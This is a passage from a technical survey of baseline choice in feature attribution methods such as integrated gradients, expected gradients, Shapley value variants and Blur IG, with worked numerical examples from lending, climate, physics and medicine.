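Expected gradients resembles SmoothGrad when the baselines are noisy copies of the input, x′ = x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise. Sturmfels and colleagues make the comparison with a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input. The two methods then average these quantities:

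SmoothGrad: (xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + ε)

Expected gradients: −εᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + (1 − α)ε)

Their version of the second formula omits the minus sign, although x − x′ equals −ε. SmoothGrad takes the gradient at the noisy image, while expected gradients takes it anywhere between the noisy image and the original. SmoothGrad also multiplies the gradient by the whole noisy pixel value, while expected gradients multiplies it only by the noise.

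The second difference is large, although Sturmfels and colleagues call the methods "quite similar". For a linear model, SmoothGrad averages to βᵢxᵢ, while expected gradients averages to zero for every feature, because the noise is positive as often as negative. Completeness requires this result, since the noisy copies have the same average score as the original and there is no difference to divide among the features.

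They also suggest why SmoothGrad's pictures look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network may rely on one pixel in a group and ignore the rest. Independent noise breaks up these groups and may spread the credit across their pixels. They then ask whether it is reasonable to treat pixels as independent, and offer the training data as an alternative source of baselines, since real photographs keep the correlations between pixels.

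### The axioms for a distribution

Lundstrom and colleagues show that implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and affine scale invariance apply to baseline distributions unchanged. The other axioms refer to the baseline's values or output, so they had to be rewritten:

| Axiom | Version for a baseline distribution |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. |
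| Sensitivity | If every baseline equals the input in all features but one, and the average output over the baselines differs from the output at the input, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. |
| Symmetry preservation | If two features are interchangeable in the function, equal in the input and exchangeable in the distribution, they get equal attributions. |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If the output never falls when features move from any of the baselines towards the input, no attribution is negative. |

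Expected gradients satisfies all of these, but some of them require very little. Sensitivity hardly ever applies when the baselines are training examples, since they would all have to match the input in every feature but one. Even when it applies, positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose F = x₁, the input is 0, and the baselines are −1 and 1 with equal probability. The feature's attribution is 1 relative to the first baseline and −1 relative to the second, so its average attribution is 0, although the output at the input differs from the output at either baseline. The rewritten axiom allows this because the average output over the baselines equals the output at the input.

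Erion and colleagues say that expected gradients preserves symmetry because it averages a method that does, but this is true only when the two features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with F = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p, and the second, independently, with probability q. At the input (2, 2), the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, two features that play identical roles in F get 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. The version of the axiom by Lundstrom and colleagues does not cover this case because it requires exchangeable features. It rarely applies to real data, where two features rarely have the same distribution.

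### Three ways to switch a feature off

The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect as features switch on in every possible order, so it depends on what the model's output is when only some features are on. In "The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation", Sundararajan and Najmi compare three ways of defining that output for a set S of features:

| Way of switching features off | Output when only the features in S are on |
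|---|---|
| One baseline | F with the features in S taken from the input and the rest from the baseline |
| Random baselines | The same, averaged over baselines drawn from a distribution |
| Conditional expectation | The average of F over the cases in the data that match the input on S |

Random baselines and conditional expectation differ when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses age and weight, and the person is six years old. When age is kept and weight is removed, random baselines fill in weights from the whole population, including 90 kilograms, while conditional expectation uses only the weights of six-year-olds. If the features are independent, the two methods give the same attributions.

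Shapley's uniqueness theorem takes each group's earnings as given, so each of these three definitions of the earnings leads to its own Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that these differences end up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless" as a reason to trust any particular explanation.

Their main example has two features, x and y, and the function F = y², which ignores x. Almost all the data are the cases (1, 1) and (1, 2), in equal numbers. The input to explain is a very rare third case, (5, 5). The output at this input is 25 and the average output is 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the features.

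With conditional expectation, switching on x = 5 leaves only the case (5, 5), so the expected output jumps from 2.5 to 25. Switching on y = 5 does the same. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole 22.5, and the second gets nothing. Over both orders, each gets 11.25, although the function never uses x. The other ways give x nothing:

| Way of switching features off | Attribution to x | Attribution to y |
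|---|---|---|
| One baseline, (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |
| One baseline, (1, 2) | 0 | 21 |
| Random baselines | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional expectation | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Sundararajan and Najmi use the same data to argue that conditional expectation also violates linearity, but their example instead shows that the attributions depend on which features are on the list, including features the function ignores. They add a second function, G = x. For F + G, each feature gets 13.25. For F alone, they treat y as the only feature and give it the full 22.5. G gives y nothing, so y's separate attributions add up to 22.5 instead of 13.25. If both features stay on the list throughout, y gets 11.25 from F and 2 from G, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires.

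The problem also arose with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, with coefficients of zero for the other seven features. Conditional expectation still gave non-zero attributions to those seven features, whereas a single baseline gave them zero.

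One problem is that conditional expectations are hard to estimate. If nobody else in the data has exactly the same blood pressure as the patient, fixing blood pressure leaves only the patient's own record. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise, every value became unique, and all ten features got identical attributions. They also tried averaging over patients with similar values, but the attributions depended on how similar the values had to be, and they found no clear way to decide that.

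### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, the first method in the table. It satisfies dummy and linearity, and users can choose a baseline that suits their purpose. When no single baseline is compelling, they suggest random baselines, which also satisfy both axioms.

They also claimed that, assuming completeness, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry. Lundstrom and colleagues criticised only the parallel claim about IG, but the proof for Baseline Shapley relies on the same reduction to cost sharing and so has the same gap. Linearity and affine scale invariance do not rule out negative shares of a cost that never falls.

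The claim may still be true, because demand monotonicity seems to supply the missing step, at least for polynomials. Suppose F = x₁ × x₂ and x₁ is 0 in both the input and the baseline. Doubling the units of x₁ changes neither point but halves the function. Affine scale invariance requires the attribution to x₁ to stay the same, while linearity requires it to halve, so it must be zero. If x₁ rises from 0 and the function never decreases as x₁ increases, demand monotonicity keeps the attribution to x₁ from going below zero. This argument cannot repair the proof for IG, because IG violates demand monotonicity.

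### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither random baselines nor conditional expectation is right in general. Random baselines break the correlations between features, and the resulting attributions describe what the model does. Conditional expectation keeps the correlations, so its attributions also reflect how the features occur together in the world.

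Loan decisions are the best case for being true to the model. An applicant whom a bank has refused wants to know what to change, and changing a feature the model doesn't use will not help. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from random baselines than when it came from conditional expectation.

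This result was almost guaranteed. The log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, and for a linear function random baselines give feature i the attribution βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). That is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature moves to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it.

Being true to the data makes more sense for a scientist who cares more about nature than about a particular model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to select only one gene from a correlated group, and this may be the wrong one. Conditional expectation shares credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than random baselines did. But a scientist can also change the model. When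 Chen and colleagues used an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, random baselines spread the credit too.

Giving credit to features that a model does not use can be helpful or misleading. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Conditional expectation gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, and reduced the credit of the other features. They suggest that this could help detect bias, since a model can rely on a sensitive feature through others that correlate with it. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that if a developer has deliberately left a sensitive feature out, an explanation that gives it credit could lead people to believe that the model uses it.

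The main objection to random baselines is that they create combinations of features that never occur. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, point out that a model may be perfectly accurate on real data and still behave arbitrarily on such combinations. They cite an attack in which a model relies only on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for every realistic input, but the attackers changed its behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that the explanation gave that feature no credit. This is a stronger argument than the general complaint about strange inputs, because the model's hidden reliance on the feature affects real people.

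Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It switches features off much as random baselines do, but averages only over inputs in a region that contains realistic data. This defeats the attack, because the model's behaviour outside the region no longer affects the attributions. They also find it less sensitive to correlations than conditional expectation. But restricting the inputs can again give credit to features the model doesn't use. In the example with F = y², suppose the region contains only the three combinations that occur in the data. With x fixed at 5, the only value of y in the region is 5, so x gets 11.25 again.

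*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes attributions that depend on why the features are correlated. In its linear model with two features, these attributions match those from random baselines when a common cause produces the correlation, and those from conditional expectation when each feature influences the other. Using this method requires knowing how the features influence one another, which one often cannot learn from the data alone.

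In this dispute, expected gradients is faithful to the model rather than to the data. It satisfies the dummy axiom, so a feature that the model ignores gets zero attribution, however strongly it correlates with other features. Its baselines are real training examples, but it takes most of its gradients at points that are not. For example, the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, which is no more typical of the training data than a dimmed photograph.

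### Choosing the distribution

Erion and colleagues say that expected gradients "avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline", but Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether choosing a distribution only postpones the problem. A varied distribution solves part of it. A feature no longer gets zero attribution just because it matches one arbitrary value, and the total attribution has a clear meaning as the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baselines. But someone still has to choose the distribution, and that choice can change the attributions as much as moving a single baseline can.

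Developers often assemble training data for reasons unrelated to choosing baselines, so it isn't necessarily a neutral choice. Suppose 1 percent of card payments are fraudulent, but developers train a model on a set in which half are. If the model's average score is 0.5 on the training set and 0.01 on ordinary payments, the attributions for a payment that scores 0.9 must add up to 0.4 with the training set as the baselines and 0.89 with ordinary payments. A feature that is typical of fraud will also be less unusual in the training set than among ordinary payments.

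*RelShap* (2026) reports that the choice of reference data has negligible impact as long as it follows the same distribution as the training data. It compares the training set with the full dataset, which are nearly the same population, so this doesn't show that different populations give similar explanations. *RelShap* also warns that skewed or manipulated reference data can substantially distort explanations.

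Even after someone has chosen a population, the software usually uses a small sample of it. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same person, with a new sample of 100 reference records each time. For a transformer on a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the most important feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. On two much smaller datasets, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96 percent of runs. Some of this variation may come from SHAP's random choice of feature combinations, which Hwang and colleagues could not fully control.

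One remedy is to summarise the data by a few cluster centres, so that every run uses nearly the same references. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the runs agree but moved them away from the result for the full data. For a decision tree on the credit records, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than a set threshold in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for random samples. Cluster centres are a different baseline distribution from the full data, so the explanations are consistent but compare the input with different baselines.

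Other recent work chooses the distribution of baselines to suit the case being explained or the field. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares each anomaly with similar records, which should preserve the usual relationships between features. It describes this as less arbitrary than using a fixed baseline, but the user still has to choose how to measure similarity. Similar records also tend to have similar scores, which leaves less of the prediction to explain.

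*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps random baselines, drawn from harmless network traffic. Mixing two records can produce one that breaks the rules of a network protocol, so one version of the method corrects each mixture before passing it to the model. This has the same drawback as ManifoldShap, because a feature that the model doesn't use can get credit if switching it on triggers a correction to one that the model does use.

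Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, criticizes both random and conditional replacements and proposes ones that carry no information about the label. In one example, a classifier rates the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Conditional sampling can replace "plot" with "script", which fits the sentence but itself affects the prediction, so the change in the prediction no longer measures the effect of "plot" alone. Lu's criterion resembles the older idea that a baseline should leave the model undecided, and both make the baseline depend on the labels as well as the inputs.

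The choice of baseline also affects the people who read explanations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight ways of representing absent features with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. None made decisions reliably more accurate than showing no explanation, but some made people more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high with conditional expectation, and 1.49 times as high with the average input as a single baseline.

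The participants found explanations clearest when each feature's replacement values came from that feature's own distribution, which ignores all correlations between features. They rated the all-zero baseline the most confusing. Clarity is therefore a poor guide to whether the comparison is realistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and asks researchers to report the reference and how they switched features off with their attributions. This would at least let readers see that two explanations of the same prediction disagree because they compare it with different references.

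## The baseline as the other half of a comparison

The search for a baseline without information assumes that a neutral input exists. On a rival view, no input is neutral, because an explanation answers a question of the form "why this output rather than that one?" and the baseline determines which output "that one" is. A black image, a healthy patient and an approved loan applicant can then all be good baselines, each for a different question.

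Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, use a simple model to argue that attribution requires a baseline. The model is a weighted sum of the features with no constant term. Each feature contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is its baseline value. The more obvious answer, wᵢxᵢ, is correct only for a baseline of zero. Even a model this simple has no attributions until someone chooses a baseline, so the need for one does not come from the complexity of neural networks.

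### Merrick and Taly's version

In 2017, Ankur Taly and two other researchers asked for a baseline with no signal. Merrick and Taly dropped that requirement in *The Explanation Game* (2019). They accept any reference as long as people read the attributions relative to it, and they want references to be "consciously chosen by the explainee", the person who asks for the explanation.

Their argument starts from Shapley values with random baselines. By linearity, these equal the average of the Shapley values computed for each baseline separately. Several existing methods therefore average the same one-to-one comparisons and differ only in how they weight each baseline.

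Merrick and Taly give the example of a moving company's model that recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. Of the applicants, 50 percent are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who don't, and 10 percent are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, baselines drawn at random from this pool give attributions of 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting. Merrick and Taly object to the unequal split, as Sundararajan and Najmi did in their example, but the contrastive view suggests a more favorable reading. Nine in ten applicants are men, so this applicant differs from the pool mostly in his lifting.

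Merrick and Taly propose three steps: formulate a contrastive question, approximate the attributions relative to a sample of the references that fit the question, and explain the result, including its uncertainty. To explain why grading software gave a student's work a B+, for example, they would compare it with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every submission.

The idea of relevant references comes from psychology and philosophy. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, propose that people construct their sense of what is normal after an event, from similar experiences they remember or alternatives they imagine. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, add that norms include what people think ought to happen as well as what usually happens. Norms affect which alternatives seem relevant, and so what people regard as the cause. If a bank refuses someone's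 application, they may therefore compare themselves with approved applicants, even if the bank refuses most people.

This research describes how people reason about causes. It gives good reason to expect users to find some baselines more relevant than others, but it doesn't show that a relevant baseline explains the model more accurately. It also counts against a universal default baseline, because two people with the same data can disagree about what should have happened.

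### A refused loan

Merrick and Taly tested the approach on a model that predicts whether borrowers on the website Lending Club will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, which was too high for approval. When the applicant was compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. When the applicant was compared with only accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, recent accounts received 0.11 and the other three received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

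A small linear model shows how this happens. Suppose that a bank computes

risk = 40 − 0.5 × income + debt + 4 × recent accounts

where income is in thousands of dollars and debt is a percentage of income. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 40. An applicant with an income of 50, debt of 30 and 5 recent accounts scores 40 − 25 + 30 + 20 = 65. The attributions depend on the group that supplies the baseline:

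| Comparison group | Average income, debt, accounts | Average risk | Income | Debt | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50, 28, 2 | 51 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| All approved applicants | 70, 18, 1 | 27 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Applicants who only just got approval | 52, 20, 1 | 38 | 1 | 10 | 16 |

Each attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the group's average. For accounts in the first row, that is 4 × (5 − 2) = 12.

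The applicant's income is exactly average, so it cannot explain why their risk is above average. But approved applicants earn 20,000 dollars more, which accounts for 10 points of the difference in risk. Both rows describe the same model correctly, but an applicant who saw only the first might conclude that the bank had ignored their income, while one who saw only the second might think that a low income was a large part of the problem.

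The second row also reflects how the bank formed the group. The bank approves people because the model gives them low scores, so approved applicants tend to look better on the features the model weighs heavily. Comparing a refused applicant with them almost automatically spreads the credit over those features.

The question "Why was I refused when others were approved?" fits both the second and third rows. The grading example, which uses the next grade up, supports comparing with applicants who were only just approved, but Merrick and Taly used all accepted applications for Lending Club. The choice changes the attribution to income from 10 to 1.

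### Baselines in climate science and physics

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. From a map of one year's temperatures, it estimates the global average temperature that greenhouse gases and other outside influences would produce, without the random variation of a single year. Its average error on new simulations was 0.068 °C. They then explained its estimate of 15.4 °C for one simulated map of 2022, using four baselines:

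| Baseline map | Network's output | Difference to divide | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean, the northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | The northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
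| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean, the northern Pacific |

IG and Deep SHAP, which approximates the Shapley value, gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline. The large differences between maps therefore came from the baseline, not the method.

The historical and future baselines led to more interesting findings than zero did. The far north has warmed a lot since 1850–1880 but got little attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño pattern, a natural fluctuation in the tropical Pacific, which also got little attribution. This suggests the network had learned to ignore it, as it should. Comparing two years that differ in El Niño is a direct way to check this.

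Mamalakis and colleagues read too much into the zero-baseline map when they infer that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe from being at 0 °C. They describe the task as nearly linear, and in a linear model the attribution is the weight times the distance from zero, so the tropics would get large attributions just because they are far from 0 °C.

They recommend several baselines only for regression, where the output is a quantity. For classification they think a single uninformative baseline is enough, because the classes already supply the alternatives. But the loan decision has just two classes, and the table above lists three defensible baselines for it. We know that the alternative to refusal is approval, but not which approved applicant to compare with.

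Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard example of chaos. They trained a network to forecast the system's state a short time ahead and explained the forecasts with seven methods. Because the equations are known, the researchers could also use their exact derivatives to calculate the gradient, the gradient times the input, and IG. The results fell into three groups, one for each formula, and each physics-based version fell into the matching group. When signs were included, the correlations between plain gradients and gradient-times-input methods were close to zero, ranging from −0.08 to 0.02.

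Higgs and colleagues conclude that "every attribution answers a question set by its reference", and they advise researchers to choose the baseline based on the scientific question and report it. In their experiment, IG and the Shapley value used the same baseline throughout, the system's average state, so the results from the three groups support the slightly different claim that different formulas disagree. They rely on the climate study for the effect of changing the baseline.

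In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to pick out simulated particle collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark. Physicists want to know how these collisions differ from the far more common background collisions, which involve only known processes. Bardhan and colleagues argue that a baseline of zeros is not neutral here, because some features can never be zero, an angle of zero is a particular direction, and no physical collision matches a list of zeros.

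They compared it with the average of IG over 200 background collisions, 20 from each of ten processes. They ranked the features by attribution, retrained the network on only the top few, and measured how well it separated the two kinds of collision. The background baselines did better until the network had about 15 features. Weighting each process by how often it occurs did slightly better than weighting them equally, and it also ranked the masses of certain particle jets lower. Those masses do little to separate the two kinds of collision, but they were in the top five with the other two baselines.

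This is the clearest numerical result in favour of a contrastive baseline, but the test is biased. Retraining measures which features separate signal from background, and the background baseline was meant to identify almost the same thing. The retrained networks also differ from the network whose predictions Bardhan and colleagues explained. They tried an ablation test on that original network but found no clear pattern, probably because many features overlap.

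### Baselines in medicine

Pathologists diagnose cancer from very large images of tissue, called slides, which software divides into patches and encodes as lists of numbers. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain a model's prediction for a slide with a tumour by comparing the slide with patches from 30 tumour-free slides. They reject a vector of zeros as a baseline because it may have an unintended meaning in the encoding, the average patch because it leans towards the most common class, and random patches because they may come from the same class as the slide.

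They also change the quantity that IG divides from a score to the squared distance between the network's outputs at a point on the path and at the baseline. On breast cancer slides, their method and ordinary IG were scored on how quickly the top-ranked patches lead to the right diagnosis. With one classifier, their method scored 0.950 and ordinary IG scored 0.891. With the other, the scores were 0.965 and 0.962.

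All the IG-based methods used the same opposite-class baselines, so these figures don't show that such baselines are better. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, scored 0.893 with the first classifier, slightly more than IG. The measure also starts from patches of the opposite class and replaces them with patches from the slide, so the recommended contrast is built into it. Vu and colleagues also studied kidney cancers, for which "the opposite class" is ambiguous because there are three subtypes.

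Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, explain the predictions of a network that recognises physical activity from recordings of the heart's electrical signal. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and the network was right 98.5 percent of the time. Their baseline is a recording made while sitting, because cardiologists judge changes against the heart at rest. A flat trace would be a poor neutral baseline because a doctor would read it as cardiac arrest.

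Two recordings rarely begin at the same point in the heartbeat, so subtracting one from the other could compare a peak with a trough. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting signal by up to one heartbeat to best match the recording they want to explain. They then divide each heartbeat into four parts. The two parts that roughly contain the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the main spike, almost always got the highest scores.

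This is plausible, since exercise changes both waves while the main spike stays much the same. But the procedure also contributes to this result, because the spike dominates the match between the recordings, so aligning them tends to line up the spikes and make the difference there small. Getnet and colleagues do not report a numerical comparison with a baseline of zeros, which would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the baseline.

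Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a network to detect depression from the brain recordings of 140 people, half of them patients. Changing IG's baseline left the ranking of the 19 electrodes largely the same. One baseline was a signal of zeros. In their methods section, they describe the other as random noise with the same average and spread as the data, but in their results section they call it specific to each subject.

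The result suggests that the baseline doesn't always matter, but the test was a mild one. The researchers had standardised the signals, so zero was each electrode's average, and the noise they describe would vary around the same average. They also averaged the absolute attributions over time and over people before ranking the electrodes, which can hide large changes in individual explanations. Neither baseline fits a question a psychiatrist might ask, such as how a patient's recording differs from those of healthy people.

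### Where the contrastive view is hardest to apply

Some users have no contrast in mind. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes it "more or less for granted" that people who ask for explanations do have one, and calls the reference distribution the trickiest part to settle. The assumption suits a refused applicant better than an auditor who wants to know what a model relies on in general. If Kahneman and Miller are right, a user without a contrast will construct one after seeing the output, and it may differ from the one the software used.

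A default that favours no particular value can also mislead. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that a highly educated person was unlikely to earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. When they drew the baseline value of every feature uniformly from its range, almost all the attribution, −0.79, went to capital gains. More than 90 percent of people in the data, including this person, have no capital gains, but a uniform draw is almost never exactly zero.

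Merrick and Taly suggest finding the relevant contrasts by computing attributions relative to many individual references and grouping the references that give similar results. For the same person, education got an attribution of −0.47 relative to one small group and almost nothing relative to the largest, which consisted of people with similarly low predictions. A user could look through such groups and pick a comparison. But someone has to choose the number of groups, and Merrick and Taly say they chose five arbitrarily.

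More seriously, the choice of contrast can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the bank's model also adds 10 points for living in a certain district, and the bank refuses a resident who scores 45 but would have scored 35 and got the loan without those points. The district's attribution is zero if the bank compares the resident with approved applicants from the same district, and 10 if it compares them with approved applicants from elsewhere. Those 10 points are more than the 5 by which the resident missed approval. Both comparisons satisfy every axiom, and the bank could defend the first as comparing like with like.

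Unlike the attack that Taufiq and colleagues cite, this requires no tampering with the model. Merrick and Taly would answer that the applicant should choose the comparison, but the bank holds the data, and a refused applicant usually cannot assemble a group of approved ones. Requiring the bank to name its comparison group would help more, because an applicant who reads "approved applicants from your district" can ask why the group is limited to that district. A regulator could also set the group in advance.

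An average may not match any case that occurs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that Shapley values can answer "why this output rather than the average output?" when no possible case has the average output. If a model gives half of all applicants 0 and the other half 1, the average is 0.5, a score no applicant receives. In the Lorenz system, two of the three variables average to zero in the long run because the system is symmetric. But when both are exactly zero, the equations keep them there and the third variable shrinks to zero, so a system started in its average state would come to rest and never behave chaotically.

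Merrick and Taly avoid this problem by comparing the input with actual cases and averaging the attributions, as expected gradients also does. But the average can hide a feature's importance when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, as happened in a model they trained to predict bicycle rentals. For an evening hour with a prediction of 210 rentals, the time of day got an average attribution of only 3, even though it had the largest attribution in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons. It got 140 relative to a group of references that averaged 28 rentals, and −247 relative to a group that averaged 375.

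### Contrast and missing information

A baseline that represents missing information is meant to work for every prediction a model makes, while a contrastive baseline is chosen to answer a particular question. The two approaches can lead to different baselines for the same prediction. In the bank's original model, the natural way to represent missing information is an applicant with no income, no debt and no recent accounts. That baseline scores 40, exactly on the threshold, so the model is also undecided there, as some people want it to be at a baseline. Against this baseline, the attributions for the applicant who scored 65 are −25 for income, 30 for debt and 20 for accounts. Against all approved applicants, they are 10, 12 and 16.

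The attribution to income changes sign with the baseline. An income of 50,000 dollars lowers the applicant's risk compared with no income, and raises it compared with the incomes of people the bank approved. Both statements are true, but only the second helps explain why this person was refused when others were not. It may not tell the applicant what to change. The first is more useful for checking that the model counts income in an applicant's favour.

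The two views also differ on what disqualifies a baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues objected to the maximum distance baseline because it contains a lot of information about the image. By that standard, healthy tissue is a bad baseline for a tumour slide because it is full of information, whereas on the contrastive view that information is the reason to use it.

The contrastive view works best when a feature means the same thing in both inputs, as income does for two applicants or the temperature at one location does for two years. Getnet and colleagues had to align heartbeats to achieve this. Photographs usually have no such correspondence. If a photograph of a ferry is the baseline for explaining why a network labelled a picture "fireboat" rather than "ferry", a pixel on the fireboat's hull might line up with a patch of sky. A black or blurred image may be a more practical baseline, even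 though few people would ask why the picture shows a fireboat rather than nothing.

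## Changing the path instead of the baseline

Some researchers accept a simple baseline, such as a black image, and change the path from it to the input. They object that a straight path passes through images unlike anything in the training data and picks up noise there. Changing the path gives up little, because a path that does not depend on the model still satisfies all the axioms that path methods share.

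### What happens along the straight line

The points between a uniform baseline and a photograph are faded copies of the photograph, and much of the rise in the score happens while the image is still faint. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), using 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. With a grey baseline, 90 percent of the rise was complete after 28 percent of the path for the network Inception-v3, 38 percent for ResNet-50 and 49 percent for VGG-19.

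For Inception-v3, then, nine tenths of the change in output that IG divides among the pixels comes from copies of the photographs with about a quarter of their original contrast or less. Training does little to control how a network behaves on such off-distribution inputs.

The flat remainder of the path causes a different problem. It adds only 10 percent to the score, but Miglani and colleagues found that it contributed 1.7 to 2.5 times as much to the attributions as the steep part, depending on the network. Its large positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum but remain visible in the picture. This finding is compatible with *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which shows large gradients accumulating near the start of the path, because the sum of the attributions grows mostly there.

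*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) explains where these attributions come from. Very close to any point on the line there are images with much higher and much lower scores, so the gradient is steep in directions that the path doesn't follow. If one step gives two pixels attributions of 5 and −5, the score stays the same but both pixels stand out. Such errors would cancel over many steps if the gradients were uncorrelated, but Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different steps tend to be correlated.

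One remedy is to end the path where the score flattens out, but this changes which prediction the attributions explain. The steep part of the path runs from the baseline to a faded photograph, so the attributions from that part alone are exactly the IG attributions for the faded photograph. Miglani and colleagues shortened the path this way and got better results on an ablation test (0.284 against 0.249 for Inception-v3). *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also favours the steep region, and gives an example in which the gradient 2 percent of the way along the path is enough for a convincing picture.

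### Blur Integrated Gradients

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) replaces fading with blurring. The path starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur. At each step, a pixel's attribution grows by its gradient times the change in its value.

Xu and colleagues chose the blur path because blurring only destroys information. As a Gaussian blur increases, no bright spot gets brighter and no dark spot gets darker, so no new edges or textures appear. Under some further conditions, such as treating all directions alike, the Gaussian is the only kind of blur with this property. Fading to black makes dark spots darker, and blending with random noise creates spots that were never in the photograph. Xu and colleagues say such spots cause stray attributions around a starfish.

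The Blur IG paper's best evidence comes from a picture of a container that the network labelled "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG highlighted the top of the container. The network classified containers of similar shape and colour but without the label as "water jug", so the label seems to matter. This check doesn't rely on how the attributions look, but it covers only one case.

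They also tested whether the blurred images are more natural than the images on IG's straight-line path. For 5,000 photographs, they recorded the last wrong label the network gave before settling on the right one, and measured how far apart the two labels were in a tree of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. The difference was barely significant, with a test statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660.

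Blur IG satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. It violates symmetry, because two interchangeable pixels with the same brightness can have different neighbours and so change differently as the blur decreases. Xu and colleagues argue that symmetry makes sense only when the input has no geometry. They also cite a theorem that every path method satisfies affine scale invariance, but Blur IG violates that axiom too. Changing the units of a single pixel changes the values its neighbours take when they are blurred with it. This hardly matters for photographs, whose pixels share a scale.

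A pixel's value can also change along the path and then return to where it started. Suppose a mid-grey pixel lies between two white ones in a photograph that is mid-grey on average. The pixel is mid-grey under heavy blur, brighter under lighter blur because of its white neighbours, and mid-grey again in the sharp photograph. It can therefore get a non-zero attribution, whereas IG along a straight line from the same heavily blurred image would give it zero because its start and end values are equal.

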